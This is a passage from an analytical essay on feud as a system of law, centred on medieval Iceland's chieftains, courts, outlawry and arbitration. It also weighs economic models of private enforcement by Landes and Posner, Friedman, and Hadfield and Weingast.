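These studies support Gluckman's argument about residence much better than his argument about marriage. Separating brothers seems to reduce fighting, but marrying their sisters to the neighbours may not. This suggests that a Nuer man who moved to his uncle's village would have done more for peace than a sister who married into it. But the residence results also have a simpler explanation than divided loyalty, which is that men who live apart are slower to gather for an attack, whatever they feel about the other side.

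The marriage results are not decisive against Gluckman either. People tend to marry and quarrel with those they meet, so frequent marriage and frequent fighting could occur together even if marriage made each quarrel easier to settle. Feuds can also reduce marriage, because two families cannot easily negotiate a wedding while they are at feud. Finally, Grueter and White measured warfare between communities, which includes much more than feud.

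Gluckman's claim was about what happens after a quarrel has begun, but these comparisons measure how often fighting occurs. A closer test would follow many killings in one society, record how many people had kin or in-laws on both sides of each dispute, and see whether the disputes with more such people ended sooner and with fewer deaths. Evans-Pritchard's description of near and distant feuds suggests they would, but he did not count the cases.

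## Courts without police in medieval Iceland

Icelanders with friends on both sides of a quarrel often pressed for peace. In one saga, farmers who step between two chieftains explain that "we are friends of both and are obliged to intervene". Sigurðsson's *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland* argues that many mediators acted because they could not support one friend without betraying another. Icelanders could also go to court. The courts had judges, juries and exact rules of pleading, but no official had the job of carrying out a verdict.

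### Chieftains and assemblies

The early settlers had varied origins, shared no single legal tradition and competed for scarce resources. This soon led to conflicts, as Włodzimierz Gogłoza notes in *Adjudication of Disputes* (2020). By about 930 they had created the Althing and a network of local assemblies, all of which depended on the chieftains, or *goðar*.

Under the laws in *Grágás*, Iceland had 39 chieftaincies, twelve in the northern quarter and nine in each of the others. A chieftaincy was private property that its holder, the *goði*, could sell, give away or leave to an heir, but it was worth little without followers. A householder could choose his *goði* and change once a year, though he normally had to choose one from his own quarter.

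Farmers backed their *goði* in his struggles with other chieftains, and he took over their disputes with other chieftains' followers. According to Sigurðsson, he had to help even a farmer with a poor case, because refusing would show his other followers that they could not rely on him. A *goði* who won cases attracted more farmers, which made him stronger in the next case.

Three chieftains (*goðar*) ran each local assembly, which met in spring to hear lawsuits. At the Althing in early summer, the chieftains sat on the law council and named the judges, who were assigned by lot to the four Quarter Courts. According to Dunn's notes on Miller, each Quarter Court had 36 judges, and 31 had to agree. A deadlocked case could go to the Fifth Court, which decided by majority. As Byock explains in *Viking Age Iceland* (2001), the judges and jurors were laymen, and the jurors, usually twelve farmers,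 told the court what they believed had happened.

The lawspeaker, who served for three years, recited the laws at the Althing and held the only paid office in the country. He could not order an arrest, but his standing could make him useful as an arbitrator. In 999 or 1000, Christians and pagans at the Althing declared that they would no longer live under the same laws. The lawspeaker Þorgeirr, himself a pagan, ruled that everyone must be baptised, but that people could go on eating horsemeat and leaving unwanted infants outdoors to die. His ruling held because he had made both sides pledge beforehand to accept it.

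Icelanders first wrote down their laws in the winter of 1117–18, according to the Center for Hellenic Studies' *From Lawspeaker to Lawbook*, but the surviving manuscripts of *Grágás* date from after Norway took over. *Law and Fiction in Medieval Iceland* (McSweeney, 2014) suggests that their compilers selected from older law to criticise the hierarchical society they lived in. If so, the compilers had a reason to exaggerate how free and equal Icelanders had once been. They probably did not invent the procedures, since many of these also appear in the sagas.

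### From the killing to the verdict

A killer had to announce what he had done. In *Njal's Saga* (published by Project Gutenberg as *The Story of Burnt Njal*), a man named Thord kills a member of a rival household with an axe. He finds the household's herdsman, tells him who did it and where the body lies, and asks him to take the news home.

Icelanders called a killing that nobody acknowledged *morð*, or murder, and considered it a much worse crime than an open killing. Neff (1982), in *Parties to court actions in Saga Age Iceland, 930-1030 AD*, studied 118 lawsuits and found only one over such a killing. This count cannot show how common secret killings were, because nobody could sue an unidentified killer. Announcing a killing did not excuse it, but it gave the dead man's kin someone to sue or attack, and gave both sides a reason to start bargaining.

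No public official prosecuted killers. The law gave one person, usually a close male relative of the victim, the first right to sue. He could summon the killer or give notice of the suit from the Law Rock at the Althing. The website Famous Trials reprints a notice from *Njal's Saga*, in which Mord named Flosi as the defendant and demanded full outlawry. He said the case would go before the proper Quarter Court that summer, and that he was giving lawful notice in everyone's hearing. The exact words mattered because a procedural mistake could lose a case even when nobody disputed the facts.

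A court could sentence a man to lesser outlawry, which was three years' exile, or to full outlawry, which was for life. Lesser outlawry gave people time to calm down. *Understanding Outlawry in Medieval Iceland* explains that a full outlaw lost all his property and that nobody was allowed to help him or carry him out of Iceland. He was therefore trapped on the island, and anyone could kill him.

The threat of outlawry also gave people a reason to pay compensation. *Law in “Egil’s Saga”*, from Canadian Mysteries, reprints a passage of the saga in which Steinar summons Thorstein for killing his slaves and demands lesser outlawry for each death. This was the penalty if the killer did not pay before the third sunrise. Two sentences of lesser outlawry counted as full outlawry, so a man who killed two slaves and refused to pay could lose everything he owned and perhaps his life.

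To carry out the sentence, the plaintiff could have a confiscation court seize the outlaw's property and share it out. He also had to stop the outlaw's friends and kin from sheltering him. This was hard when the outlaw was as powerful as the plaintiff.

The chieftains Einarr Þorgilsson and Hvamm-Sturla were about equally powerful. Their quarrel began in about 1157, when Einarr's sister had a child by one of Sturla's in-laws. The father denied paternity and underwent an ordeal by hot iron. The bishop in charge found him innocent and fined Einarr for the accusation. Einarr later learned the truth and went to court, and Sturla sued in turn because Einarr had never paid the fine. The courts sentenced both men to three years' exile. They stayed in Iceland and confiscated each other's property, and the following year Einarr looted Sturla's farm and set it on fire. Einarr lost a battle to Sturla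 in 1171. They made peace only in 1172, after the two most powerful chieftains in the country arbitrated.

### Handing a claim to someone stronger

Most farmers could not have fought a chieftain for fourteen years, or even got a hearing against one. Success in court depended on skilled advocates and many supporters, according to *A Land Without Lords*, an article about Byock's research. A plaintiff who lacked these could hand his claim to someone else, who pursued it as his own.

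In *Hrafnkel's Saga*, which many scholars regard as largely invented, the chieftain Hrafnkel kills a shepherd for riding a forbidden horse. He offers to support the shepherd's father, a poor farmer, for the rest of his life, but refuses arbitration because it would treat them as equals. The father transfers the claim to his nephew Sam, who knows the law but cannot find a chieftain at the Althing willing to help. Eventually two brothers from the Westfjords bring their men, who crowd around the court so tightly that Hrafnkel cannot get close enough to defend himself, and the judges outlaw him.

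Sam and the brothers then go to Hrafnkel's farm, hold the confiscation court and take his property. Sam spares his life against the brothers' advice. Some years later Hrafnkel gathers a force and takes the farm back, and the brothers decline to help Sam a second time.

The transfer gave the father's claim a chance, and economists have argued that the right to transfer claims protected the poor. But the verdict lasted only as long as Sam had enough men supporting him. Because claimants needed help, powerful people could also profit from other people's injuries. The abuses Neff found included *goðar* betraying their followers' trust and men growing rich by helping others with their lawsuits.

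People who were not weak also transferred claims. Mord was pursuing a claim that he had received from Njal's nephew Thorgeir, who was a formidable fighter but not as good a lawyer as Mord.

### Settling out of court

Andreas Heusler, a Swiss scholar of Germanic literature, counted how people in the sagas dealt with their disputes. Neff reports that Heusler found 297 acts of vengeance, 104 cases that went to arbitration and 119 lawsuits. The parties settled 60 of the lawsuits before judgment, violence stopped nine, and courts decided the remaining 50.

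Sigurðsson, who followed disputes from beginning to end, found that arbitration settled almost all the major ones. This is compatible with Heusler's count, because a single feud could include several killings but needed only one final settlement. In Sigurðsson's view, chieftains used lawsuits mainly to put pressure on their opponents. The threat of outlawry gave a defendant good reason to offer money, and a plaintiff who doubted he could enforce a sentence had good reason to accept it.

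The parties agreed by handshake to accept the result, and each side usually named the same number of arbitrators. If there were only two and they could not agree, they drew lots. Arbitrators did not have to follow formal rules of evidence, and Icelanders had no standard fine for each injury. Like the Montenegrin judges, the arbitrators usually set the losses on each side against each other and charged for the difference. They could not impose outlawry or take away land or a chieftaincy unless the parties had agreed to this beforehand. Byock points out in *Dispute Resolution in the Sagas* (1984) that many settlements had legal force even when made outside a court.

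Chieftains helped arbitrate about three-quarters of the cases Sigurðsson studied. They had to find terms that both sides could accept without losing honour. They also knew that one of the parties might some day judge them.

A man who wanted peace could instead let his opponent set the terms, which Icelanders called self-judgement. This acknowledged the opponent's power, and the opponent was expected to ask for little in return. In about 1180, the wife of a chieftain named Páll Sölvason tried to gouge out one of Hvamm-Sturla's eyes and wounded him in the face. Páll's side granted Sturla self-judgement, and he demanded the equivalent of 240 cows. Páll turned to Jón Loptsson, the most powerful chieftain in Iceland, who forced Sturla to reduce his demand. The final payment was worth 30 cows. Jón also gave Sturla gifts and offered to foster his young son Snorri.

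A settlement could also turn enemies into allies. In about 1120 the chieftain Þorgils injured Hafliði, at whose farm scribes had first written down the laws. While Hafliði was deciding what to do, a man named Ketill told him that he too had been injured, and had insisted on full justice until he came to see the demand as unreasonable. Hafliði then agreed to settle. He could set any fine, but could not demand outlawry or take Þorgils's chieftaincy or estates. Þorgils paid the fine and added five stud-horses, a gold ring and a cloak. The two men took the same side in important cases for the rest of their lives.

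Byock takes the story to show that Icelanders thought it honourable to put order ahead of absolute justice. He describes advocates and arbitrators as calming quarrels by taking charge of them, and chieftains as gaining prestige by acting as "men of moderation". In his view, feuding became a stabilising part of Icelandic life because it moved violence into courts and negotiations.

Miller gives vengeance a larger role. In a passage that First Things quotes, he argues that feud was in effect the executive power behind Icelandic judgments and settlements. A man who had lost a lawsuit paid partly because he expected an attack if he didn't. In *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking*, Miller treats vengeance, law and peacemaking as parts of one process, in which each side might kill someone, bring a lawsuit or offer terms when its turn came.

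Sigurðsson criticises both scholars for presenting mediators as benevolent men. He found only one person praised in the sagas for mediating, and that man had also helped to negotiate the final settlement. Sigurðsson thinks chieftains settled disputes mainly to gain honour and keep their followers. This is the more convincing explanation because it accounts both for chieftains making peace and for a man like Einarr burning a farm when he thought that would serve him better.

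### Paying for the dead in *Njal's Saga*

Njal and Gunnar are close friends who take turns inviting each other to a winter feast. At one feast Njal's wife, Bergthora, tells Gunnar's wife, Hallgerd, to give up her seat to Bergthora's daughter-in-law. The two women trade insults, and Hallgerd promises they will meet again. The next summer, while their husbands are at the Althing, Hallgerd sends her overseer Kol to kill Njal's servant Swart, who is cutting wood in a forest the two households share.

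Gunnar immediately offers Njal self-judgement. Njal asks for twelve ounces of silver, on condition that Gunnar be equally lenient if someone from Njal's household does harm. When Bergthora sees the money, she says that the same amount will pay for Kol. She takes on a man named Atli and the following summer sends him to kill Kol. Njal has already taken the purse to the Althing. Gunnar values the two dead men equally, and he recognises the silver Njal hands over as his own payment from the year before.

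The killings continue in this way, with each husband paying for what the other side has lost.

| Victim | Killer | Who paid | Compensation in silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swart, Njal's servant | Kol, Hallgerd's overseer | Gunnar | 12 ounces |
| Kol | Atli, Njal's servant | Njal | 12 ounces |
| Atli | Brynjolf, Hallgerd's kinsman | Gunnar | 100 |
| Brynjolf | Thord, foster-father of Njal's sons | Njal | 100 |
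| Thord | Sigmund, Gunnar's kinsman, and his companion Skiolld | Gunnar | 200 |

The payments rose with the status of the dead. Atli had asked that nobody pay a slave's price for him, so Njal valued him as a free man. Njal asked twice as much for Thord.

The payments preserved the friendship between Njal and Gunnar but did not stop the killing. Neither wife accepted her husband's settlements, and neither had to pay for the deaths she ordered. Bergthora saw the first purse of silver as money to pay for a killing she had yet to order. The feud also spread from servants to people the men of both families cared about. After Thord's death, Njal's sons agreed to keep the peace their father had made, but said they would remember the old feud if anything new came between the households. When Sigmund made up insulting verses about them, they killed him.

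The saga writer clearly shaped this sequence for effect, so it is not reliable evidence that five such killings took place. But readers had to find it plausible that two rich men could keep paying compensation for deaths while their households kept causing more. Compensation deters killing only if the people who decide to kill bear some of the cost.

Much later in the saga, Flosi and his allies burn Njal and most of his family in their house, the killing for which Mord gives notice at the Althing. Before the trial, the plaintiffs ask the chieftain Snorri for help. He refuses to go into court with them, but he expects a fight and tells them what he will do. They can fall back to his men if they are losing, and he will block the other side's way to a stronghold if they are winning. Once they have killed about as many men as they can pay for without losing their chieftaincies and farms, he will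 step in with his whole force and separate the two sides.

The lawsuit fails because of procedural errors, and the plaintiffs attack. Snorri stops the battle, as he promised. The two sides then go to arbitration. Hall of Sida, whose son has died in the fighting, gives up his right to compensation so that the others can make peace.

Snorri was neutral only in a limited sense, since his plan would have trapped the defendants and he did not stop the fighting until the plaintiffs had taken some revenge. He limited the killing to what one side could afford, which did not necessarily match the number of lives owed. The limit was still real, because each additional death would have made a settlement more expensive. The limit also depended on a third party with enough men to stop a battle.

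### Who could choose a chieftain

Modern anarchists have taken a strong interest in this system. The economist David Friedman described it in 1979, and libertarians have since used Iceland as evidence that a free market could provide law. They compare *goðar* to competing businesses and farmers to customers who could leave if the service was bad. Social anarchists reject this and see early Iceland as a network of self-governing communities of equals, an idea they take from the nineteenth-century anarchist Peter Kropotkin. In *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* (2018), Gogłoza argues that both groups project modern ideas onto a society that did not fit them.

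Gogłoza answers the libertarians by pointing out how few people could choose a *goði*. An early twelfth-century count recorded 4,560 farmers with full political rights, in a population of perhaps 60,000. A labourer living in someone else's household automatically followed the householder's *goði*. Adults without land had to join a household, usually for a year at a time, and mostly worked for food and lodging. An able-bodied person with no fixed home could be outlawed, and anyone who castrated one faced no penalty. Slaves had no political rights at all.

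The count makes the voting group look smaller than it was, because the 60,000 includes children, and each farmer headed a household of several people. Some farmers, though, had little real choice of *goði*. A tenant might find it very risky to leave a *goði* who owned his farm and perhaps his animals. The archaeologist Orri Vésteinsson estimates that there were 2,500 farm leases in the twelfth century, and describes the tenants as "not politically free in anything but the most technical sense". Sigurðsson, however, thinks that tenants made up no more than a quarter of farmers and were fairly independent.

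The social anarchists' version has even less support. Icelanders mostly lived on scattered farms, on average about a kilometre apart, and individuals owned land they could sell without asking their heirs. Groups of at least twenty farmers, called *hreppar*, organised poor relief, but only farmers with enough property could vote in them. Relatives had the first duty to support the poor. An adult who could not feed a disabled parent had to enter debt slavery to a relative who could.

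Gogłoza's criticism shows that most people reached the Icelandic courts through a householder or chieftain, if at all. It does not show that the courts failed to work. In *Violence in Medieval Iceland*, Gogłoza adds that only wealthy farmers and chieftains had the means to keep up a long feud. The evidence on status is fairly strong despite doubts about *Grágás*, because its compilers had no reason to invent rules about slavery and vagrants if they wanted to portray a free and equal society.

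### How the Commonwealth ended

A farmer's freedom to choose a *goði* also mattered less as fewer men came to hold the chieftaincies. By the early thirteenth century a few families held most of them, according to Antonsson's *History*, a survey of medieval Iceland. From about 1220 the leading men fought for control of whole regions, and later of the whole country. Snorri Sturluson, whom Jón Loptsson had offered to foster as a boy, became one of these men and a famous historian. His nephew and rival Sturla Sighvatsson died in battle in 1238, and Snorri's enemies killed him in 1241, ostensibly on the orders of King Hákon of Norway.

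Hákon had been making Icelandic chieftains his retainers. They gained his support against their rivals, but had to gradually hand over their chieftaincies to him and let him judge their quarrels with each other. A royal verdict first settled an Icelandic dispute in 1242. By the late 1250s, three men held all the chieftaincies, and all three owed him allegiance. Between 1262 and 1264, the Icelanders agreed to pay him taxes, and he guaranteed shipping and trade.

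Historians disagree about why power became so concentrated. One explanation involves the church tithe, a yearly tax of one per cent on property that Icelanders adopted in 1096 or 1097. Half of it went to the owners of local churches for upkeep and priests. Landowners who gave a whole farm to its church usually kept managing it, and the farm was exempt from the tithe. Ambitious families may have collected such farms for the income and influence. Antonsson doubts that this was the main cause, because the farms were expensive to run.

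Sverrir Jakobsson emphasises a change in ideas. In 1190 the archbishop in Norway barred chieftains from holding Church office while they pursued secular affairs. Leading families had to choose between the two, and some put all their effort into politics. They could then justify ruling large territories by appealing to a ruler's Christian duty to keep the peace. Accepting titles from the Norwegian king made their claims look more legitimate.

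A third possibility is that concentration began long before 1190, and even before the tithe. Sigurðsson counts 50 to 60 chieftaincies until the middle of the eleventh century, and fewer after that. If he is right, neither the tithe nor the archbishop can have started the process. The historian Gunnar Karlsson thought that the 36 to 39 chieftaincies in the law existed for most of the period, which would make a later cause more likely. Sigurðsson's higher number depends partly on family sagas written long afterwards, so it remains uncertain when concentration began.

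A few families already dominated Iceland before the Norwegian king became closely involved, so he probably did not start the concentration of power, though he helped complete it. His Icelandic allies still met resistance from local farmers, whose support they needed to control a region.

Icelandic law enforcement probably made the concentration of power hard to reverse, because a *goði* who won cases gained followers. Once one family held every chieftaincy in a region, a dissatisfied farmer had few alternatives. Arbitration also became less effective, because it worked best when the arbitrator was at least as powerful as the parties. By the 1250s, only the king stood above the chieftains as Jón Loptsson once had.

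New law codes in 1271 and 1281 abolished the office of *goði* and, with one minor exception, outlawed private prosecution and feud. Men from the old leading families became royal officials and had to prosecute people they had once protected. Some bloody disputes continued into the fourteenth century, but Sigurðsson considers them minor compared with the battles of 1220 to 1260. Ordinary Icelanders still valued arbitration for a time. When Bishop Árni Þorláksson began settling their disputes after 1269, the king's officials objected because they were losing their share of the fines.

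## The economics of private enforcement

The royal officials who objected to Bishop Árni's settlements stood to lose a share of the fines. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, suggested giving the whole fine to whoever caught the offender. Private individuals and firms would investigate offences and prosecute offenders, and would pay the defendant's legal costs if they lost.

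The proposal was attractive partly because it would make bribery pointless. Suppose a man faces a fine of 400, and the policeman who caught him earns the same salary whether or not he reports him. A bribe of 200 leaves them both better off. An enforcer who could keep the fine would have no reason to take less than 400.

William Landes and Richard Posner replied almost at once in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974), pointing out that England had used a similar system for centuries. Parliament and the towns paid bounties for convictions, enforcers split fines with the Crown, and there were no public prosecutors. The English gradually abandoned this system in the nineteenth century, and Landes and Posner suspected there were good economic reasons for the change.

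### Why a high fine attracts too many enforcers

The argument starts from the formula used for kin liability, F = H/p, in which the fine equals the harm divided by the chance that the offender pays. If the harm is 100 and detection is certain, the fine is 100. If hiding the offense cuts the chance of detection to a quarter, the fine has to be 400.

The simple formula leaves out the cost of bringing a case. Polinsky and Shavell (1992), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, showed that the best fine also rises with any enforcement cost that grows with the number of offenders, but that fixed costs do not affect it directly. In Iceland, a killer's fine should therefore have covered the cost of gathering men for the lawsuit against him, but not the cost of holding the Althing, which would have met anyway.

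A government can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. Catching one offender in four and fining him 400 should deter about as well as catching all of them and fining each 100, with far fewer police. Landes and Posner argued that private enforcers would undo this saving. With the higher fine and one offender in four caught, enforcers collect an average of 100 for every offence committed. If catching a quarter of the offenders costs only 40 per offence, they make a profit of 60. That profit attracts more enforcers, which raises the detection rate above a quarter, and they keep entering until their total spending equals the fines they collect.

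When enforcement is private, the fine is both the penalty for an offence and the reward for catching the offender. The right penalty is usually too large a reward, so society spends more on enforcement than it needs to. Cutting the fine would drive some enforcers out, but it would also weaken deterrence.

Competing enforcers also ignore the fact that each conviction deters other offences and so reduces the fines available to the rest. A single firm that owned all the claims would bear this loss itself and would therefore enforce less, though Landes and Posner calculated that it would still enforce too much. In their analysis, a system in which victims own the claims falls between the two.

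By contrast, people buy too little protection when they have to pay for it and cannot recover the cost through fines, because their neighbours benefit from the deterrence for free. A family that takes revenge on a violent man is in a similar position, since it makes the whole valley safer but bears the danger alone. Private enforcement can therefore produce too much effort or too little, depending on how much the enforcer gains.

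Rewarding whoever comes first creates another problem, because the offender can turn himself in and claim his own fine. Landes and Posner imagine a thief who steals $10 at a time, faces a fine of $1,000 and has a one in a hundred chance of being caught, so his expected cost per theft is $10. If he sees an enforcer closing in and surrenders first, he pays the fine to himself and only has to return the stolen $10, which reduces his expected cost per theft to ten cents.

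Landes and Posner explicitly compared private enforcers with an ideal public system, and did not claim that actual police forces do better. They also made an exception for cases in which the victim already knows who is responsible, as in most broken contracts and road accidents. In those cases the fine does not have to exceed the harm and the cost of the case, so no one has a reason to spend too much on detection. For feud, this exception matters more than the main result, because when an Icelandic or Albanian killer announced what he had done, no one had to find out who was responsible.

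### Friedman's reply and the secret killer

David Friedman's 1979 article on Iceland described institutions that "might almost have been invented by a mad economist" to test how far markets could replace government. It also answered Landes and Posner. Because an Icelandic claim belonged to the victim or the victim's kin, several enforcers did not waste effort chasing the same offender, and the offender could not collect his own fine.

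Friedman also argued that an offender often knew in advance who would come after him, because everyone in the district knew who an Icelandic farmer's kin and chieftain were. If a chieftain pursued even cases that cost him more than he won, people learned to leave his followers alone. He and his followers thus kept much of the benefit of this deterrence, which an anonymous bounty hunter could not do.

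Friedman (1984), in *Efficient Institutions for the Private Enforcement of Law*, proposed a rule that would remove the excess enforcement altogether. The court would fix the expected punishment and let the fine vary with the share of offenders a firm catches. If the expected punishment is 100, a firm that catches half of its offenders may charge each of them 200, and a firm that catches a quarter may charge 400. Both take in an average of 100 per offence, so neither can raise its revenue by catching more offenders. Each firm keeps what is left after paying to catch offenders and collect from them, so it looks for the cheapest combination of the two, which is also the cheapest for society.

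This solves the problem in theory, but the court has to know how often each firm catches its offenders, and a firm would have good reason to report a low figure. Friedman also discussed precautions such as locks. People spend the efficient amount on them only if a lock affects nobody except its owner. If the burglar goes next door instead, people will buy too many locks. The same objection applies to relying on a frightening chieftain for protection when the neighbours have a weaker one.

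No feuding society calculated fines in this way, but the formula helps explain why Icelanders treated secret killing so severely. If the fine for an open killing is 100, the fine for a secret killing with a one in four chance of discovery should be at least 400. At 300, the killer would expect to pay only 75 and would do better to hide the body. But few men could pay 400, so a society without prisons needs a penalty other than money, such as the outlawry the Icelanders used.

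The fit is only approximate, because an Icelandic court could also outlaw a man for an open killing, as Mord asked it to do with Flosi. But in practice an open killer had a better chance of reaching a settlement before he was outlawed.

### What a feud has to do to work as law

Friedman later extended the argument beyond Iceland. *Feud Law* reduces the system to the threat that if you wrong me, I will harm you unless you compensate me. Friedman thinks such a system has to solve four problems before it can function as law, and that real societies have solved all of them.

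In a feud system, a threat has to be more believable when the person making it is in the right. If it works equally well against the innocent, it is just extortion. In Iceland, a man who ignored a verdict became an outlaw, and friends who fought for him could expect to lose further lawsuits. The Romanichal, the main Romany group in Britain, have no code or court for this. If a man breaks the community's norms and will not pay, his friends don't support him against his opponent, whose own friends do turn up.

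Private enforcement also requires people to carry out threats when doing so is dangerous and no longer benefits them. Friedman compares vengefulness to the behaviour of birds and fish that fight harder the further an intruder comes into their territory. An angry man may be killed, but people who know that he will lose his temper have a reason not to wrong him. Concern for reputation has a similar effect. When someone is killed, the victim's kin inherit the claim, and they want both the money and the safety that comes from being known to pursue it.

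His other two problems are protecting the weak and ending feuds. Arbitration helps end feuds because a man can pay what a respected third party tells him to without looking like an easy target. Somali clans had another method. When killings between them became too frequent, they agreed to raise the payment for each death.

Friedman shows that these devices exist, but not that they worked well. A Somali clan that raises the payment owed for a killing has evidently found the old amount too low to deter people.

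Friedman's account of the Hatfields and McCoys, two families on the border of Kentucky and West Virginia, gives some support to the idea that victims should own their claims. In 1882 three McCoys fatally wounded a Hatfield, and the Hatfields killed all three. The McCoys obtained warrants from a Kentucky court, but nothing more happened for five years. Then a new governor of Kentucky offered rewards for the killers. Posses crossed into West Virginia, the Hatfield side burned a McCoy house and killed two of the family, and bounty hunters, most of them unconnected to the McCoys, fought a West Virginia posse. Friedman believes that the feud would otherwise have ended with four deaths. A stranger working for a reward has no reason to let a claim drop, as a family can. However, the governor was acting for a friend who had lost a lawsuit over land to the head of the Hatfields.

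### Agreeing on what counts as a wrong

Solving Friedman's first problem, how to make rightful threats more believable, depends on other people agreeing about who is in the right. Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and political scientist Barry Weingast built a model to show why this agreement has to be public.

The model has one seller, two buyers and nobody who can enforce a deal. Suppose the goods are worth 10 to each buyer, who pays 7, and cost the seller 4 per buyer to supply properly. Occasionally he can save the 4 by delivering something worthless to one buyer. If only that buyer stays away for the next round, the seller loses a profit of 3, so he gains by cheating. If both stay away, he loses 6, so cheating leaves him worse off as long as he cares enough about the next round.

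A boycott requires the second buyer to give up a purchase over the first buyer's complaint. He may not agree with the complaint, because each buyer has private reasons for thinking a delivery good or bad. The seller does not know these reasons either, so he cannot predict, and therefore cannot avoid, what will offend them. Hadfield and Weingast propose an institution that publicly declares which acts are wrongful but has no power to punish them. Elders, a merchant guild or a supreme court could do this.

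A buyer joins a boycott because, if he did not, the other buyers would infer that he no longer found the system worth supporting. The threat of a boycott would then no longer deter the seller from cheating him too.

A buyer will join a boycott of a cheating seller only if the public standard of cheating agrees with his own often enough. Suppose an undeterred seller would cheat him in one round out of five. Buying still brings him an average profit of 1, which he loses by sitting out a round. If the public standard condemns half of what he regards as cheating, deterring that half raises his average profit to 2, and he recovers the lost profit in a single later round. If the standard condemns only a twentieth, he gains 0.1 a round and needs at least ten rounds. Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain why law tends to be general, stable and open to argument. People have to be able to predict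 that it will cover their own future complaints.

Iceland, one of Hadfield and Weingast's historical examples, had much of what their model requires. The lawspeaker recited the rules, plaintiffs gave notice in public, and farmers across the country learned from verdicts whom they must not shelter. The model fits outlawry particularly well, because it assumes that every punisher is needed, and an outlaw could escape his penalty if just one farm took him in. It fits armed support less well, because when hundreds of men gathered at a court, one farmer could stay at home without affecting the outcome or leading anyone to conclude that the law had failed. Hadfield and Weingast also proved only that such an order can hold together once it exists, and left open how one starts.

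### Were Icelanders poorer than people with kings?

If private enforcement was badly inefficient, Icelanders might have been noticeably poorer than other medieval Europeans. That comparison is fairer than one with a modern state, which no medieval European could have had. Geloso and Leeson (2020), in *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane?*, looked for such a gap in data on heights, wages and population. Anarcho-capitalists think that private institutions could replace all government, and they often cite Iceland.

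Badly fed children grow into shorter adults, so archaeologists' measurements of skeletons give a rough idea of poverty. Icelanders of the ninth to eleventh centuries averaged 172.3 centimetres, compared with 170.2 in twelfth-century Norway, 172.2 in thirteenth-century Denmark, 171.8 in thirteenth- and fourteenth-century England, and 176 in tenth- and eleventh-century Sweden. A later Icelandic figure of 175.2 comes from only six skeletons and covers a period that runs to the sixteenth century, long after the Commonwealth ended. Nobody knows whether the people measured were rich or poor.

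Geloso and Leeson based their figure for Icelandic wages on Friedman's estimate of what a woman could earn by making cloth in about 1200. They raised this estimate to allow for faster weaving, then multiplied it by 1.33, the ratio of men's to women's pay in England. This gave an Icelandic man about 48 grams of silver a year, against 311 for an Englishman in the 1260s. Because many goods were much cheaper in Iceland, they worked out what each wage could buy. They also deducted between a quarter and a half of the English wage for payments to feudal lords.

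| What a year's wage could buy | England, before deductions | England, after deductions | Iceland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef (lb) | 996 | 498–747 | 739 |
| Wool (lb) | 111 | 56–83 | 142 |
| Butter (lb) | 269 | 135–202 | 106 |
| Cheese (lb) | 520 | 260–390 | 106 |
| Tallow (lb) | 220 | 110–165 | 106 |
| Dried fish | 320 | 160–240 | 319 |

Before the deduction, the Englishman is clearly better off. Afterwards the result is mixed, and Geloso and Leeson give a slight edge to Iceland, partly because its land was so much poorer. The comparison therefore depends on the deduction, which is doubtful. The rates describe what lords took from farm output, which a labourer on a yearly contract did not necessarily pay out of his wages. Icelandic tenants paid rent too, and Geloso and Leeson deducted nothing for it. But the table may understate Icelandic pay, because Friedman's figure excludes room and board,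 while the English wage includes payment in kind.

Population is the weakest of the three measures. Iceland's population grew from about 30,000 in 925 to 70,000 in 1100, a factor of 2.33. Over a longer period, from 800 to 1100, the population of the British Isles grew by a factor of 2.5, France's by 1.55 and Germany's by 1.23. In the next century Iceland's population did not grow, while the other three grew by between 29 and 50 per cent. Geloso and Leeson suggest that Iceland was too remote to benefit from the growth of European trade. They are less cautious about its earlier growth, though settlers had only just reached an empty island and their numbers would probably have risen quickly under almost any laws.

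The figures are good enough to rule out the idea that living without a king made Icelanders dramatically poorer. They can't show how well Icelandic law worked, because soil, fish and trade also affected incomes. England at this time also left much enforcement in private hands, so the comparison is between a private system and a mixed one.

### Weak victims and strong offenders

Average incomes are also little guide to who could get justice. On this question, Friedman relies on the Icelandic right to transfer a claim. An old man with no allies might get little of the money from whoever took over his case, but the offender would still have paid, and others would notice.

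A victim can transfer his claim to a stronger neighbour only if the claim is worth taking. Suppose the compensation is 100 and the neighbour has an even chance of collecting it. His expected compensation is 50, so he will take the claim if the case costs him 20. Against a chieftain, his chance might fall to one in ten and the cost rise to 80. His expected compensation would then be only 10, so he would refuse the claim even if it were free. Sam's trouble finding a chieftain to help him against Hrafnkel is consistent with this.

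According to the formula, a chieftain who pays for one offence in ten should owe 1,000 when he does pay, which is ten times the usual amount. Icelandic arbitrators were unlikely to charge a powerful man that much, because they had to find terms he would accept. Landes and Posner worried about too much enforcement, but there was probably too little against the strongest men in Iceland.

It also matters who keeps the compensation. Landes and Posner imagine a railway that must pay for the accidents it causes at crossings, but the money goes to strangers who sue it rather than to the people it injures. After enough accidents, people stop using the crossings, and the railway no longer has to be careful. A poor farmer who had to give away most of his compensation might likewise have stopped grazing his animals near a violent neighbour, and so lost the use of his pasture without there being any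 offence to punish.

Somalis addressed the problem of weak victims by organising beforehand. A man belonged to a group whose members shared any compensation he received, so they had money and their reputation at stake when someone injured him. Unlike an Icelandic neighbour, they had also committed themselves to helping him before knowing who the offender would be. But a small group was still at a disadvantage against a large one.

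Hadfield and Weingast's model allows the same unfairness. If two buyers are enough to punish the seller, the public rules have to protect those two but can ignore a third. In their example, the first two belong to an elite and the third is a peasant. The rules only have to serve the people needed to enforce them, which may explain why Icelandic law took such care over householders' claims but allowed anyone to castrate a vagrant.

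### The cost of arming, and the argument from survival

Landes and Posner assumed that catching and convicting an offender costs the same whoever does it. In a feud that is unlikely, because each side's spending on armed supporters forces the other to spend more. If two families fight over a claim worth 100, and each family's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on men and weapons, each will spend 25. Together they spend half the value of the claim, yet each has the same even chance of winning as if neither had spent anything. A court with its own police avoids much of this spending by making private armies useless, though it has to pay for the police.

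Threatening a fight may take few resources if people rarely have to act on the threat. But Icelanders had to keep the threat believable, and a chieftain who let his following shrink would soon have had to give way in court. Nobody has measured what Icelanders spent on keeping their threats believable, and Geloso and Leeson's figures do not isolate it.

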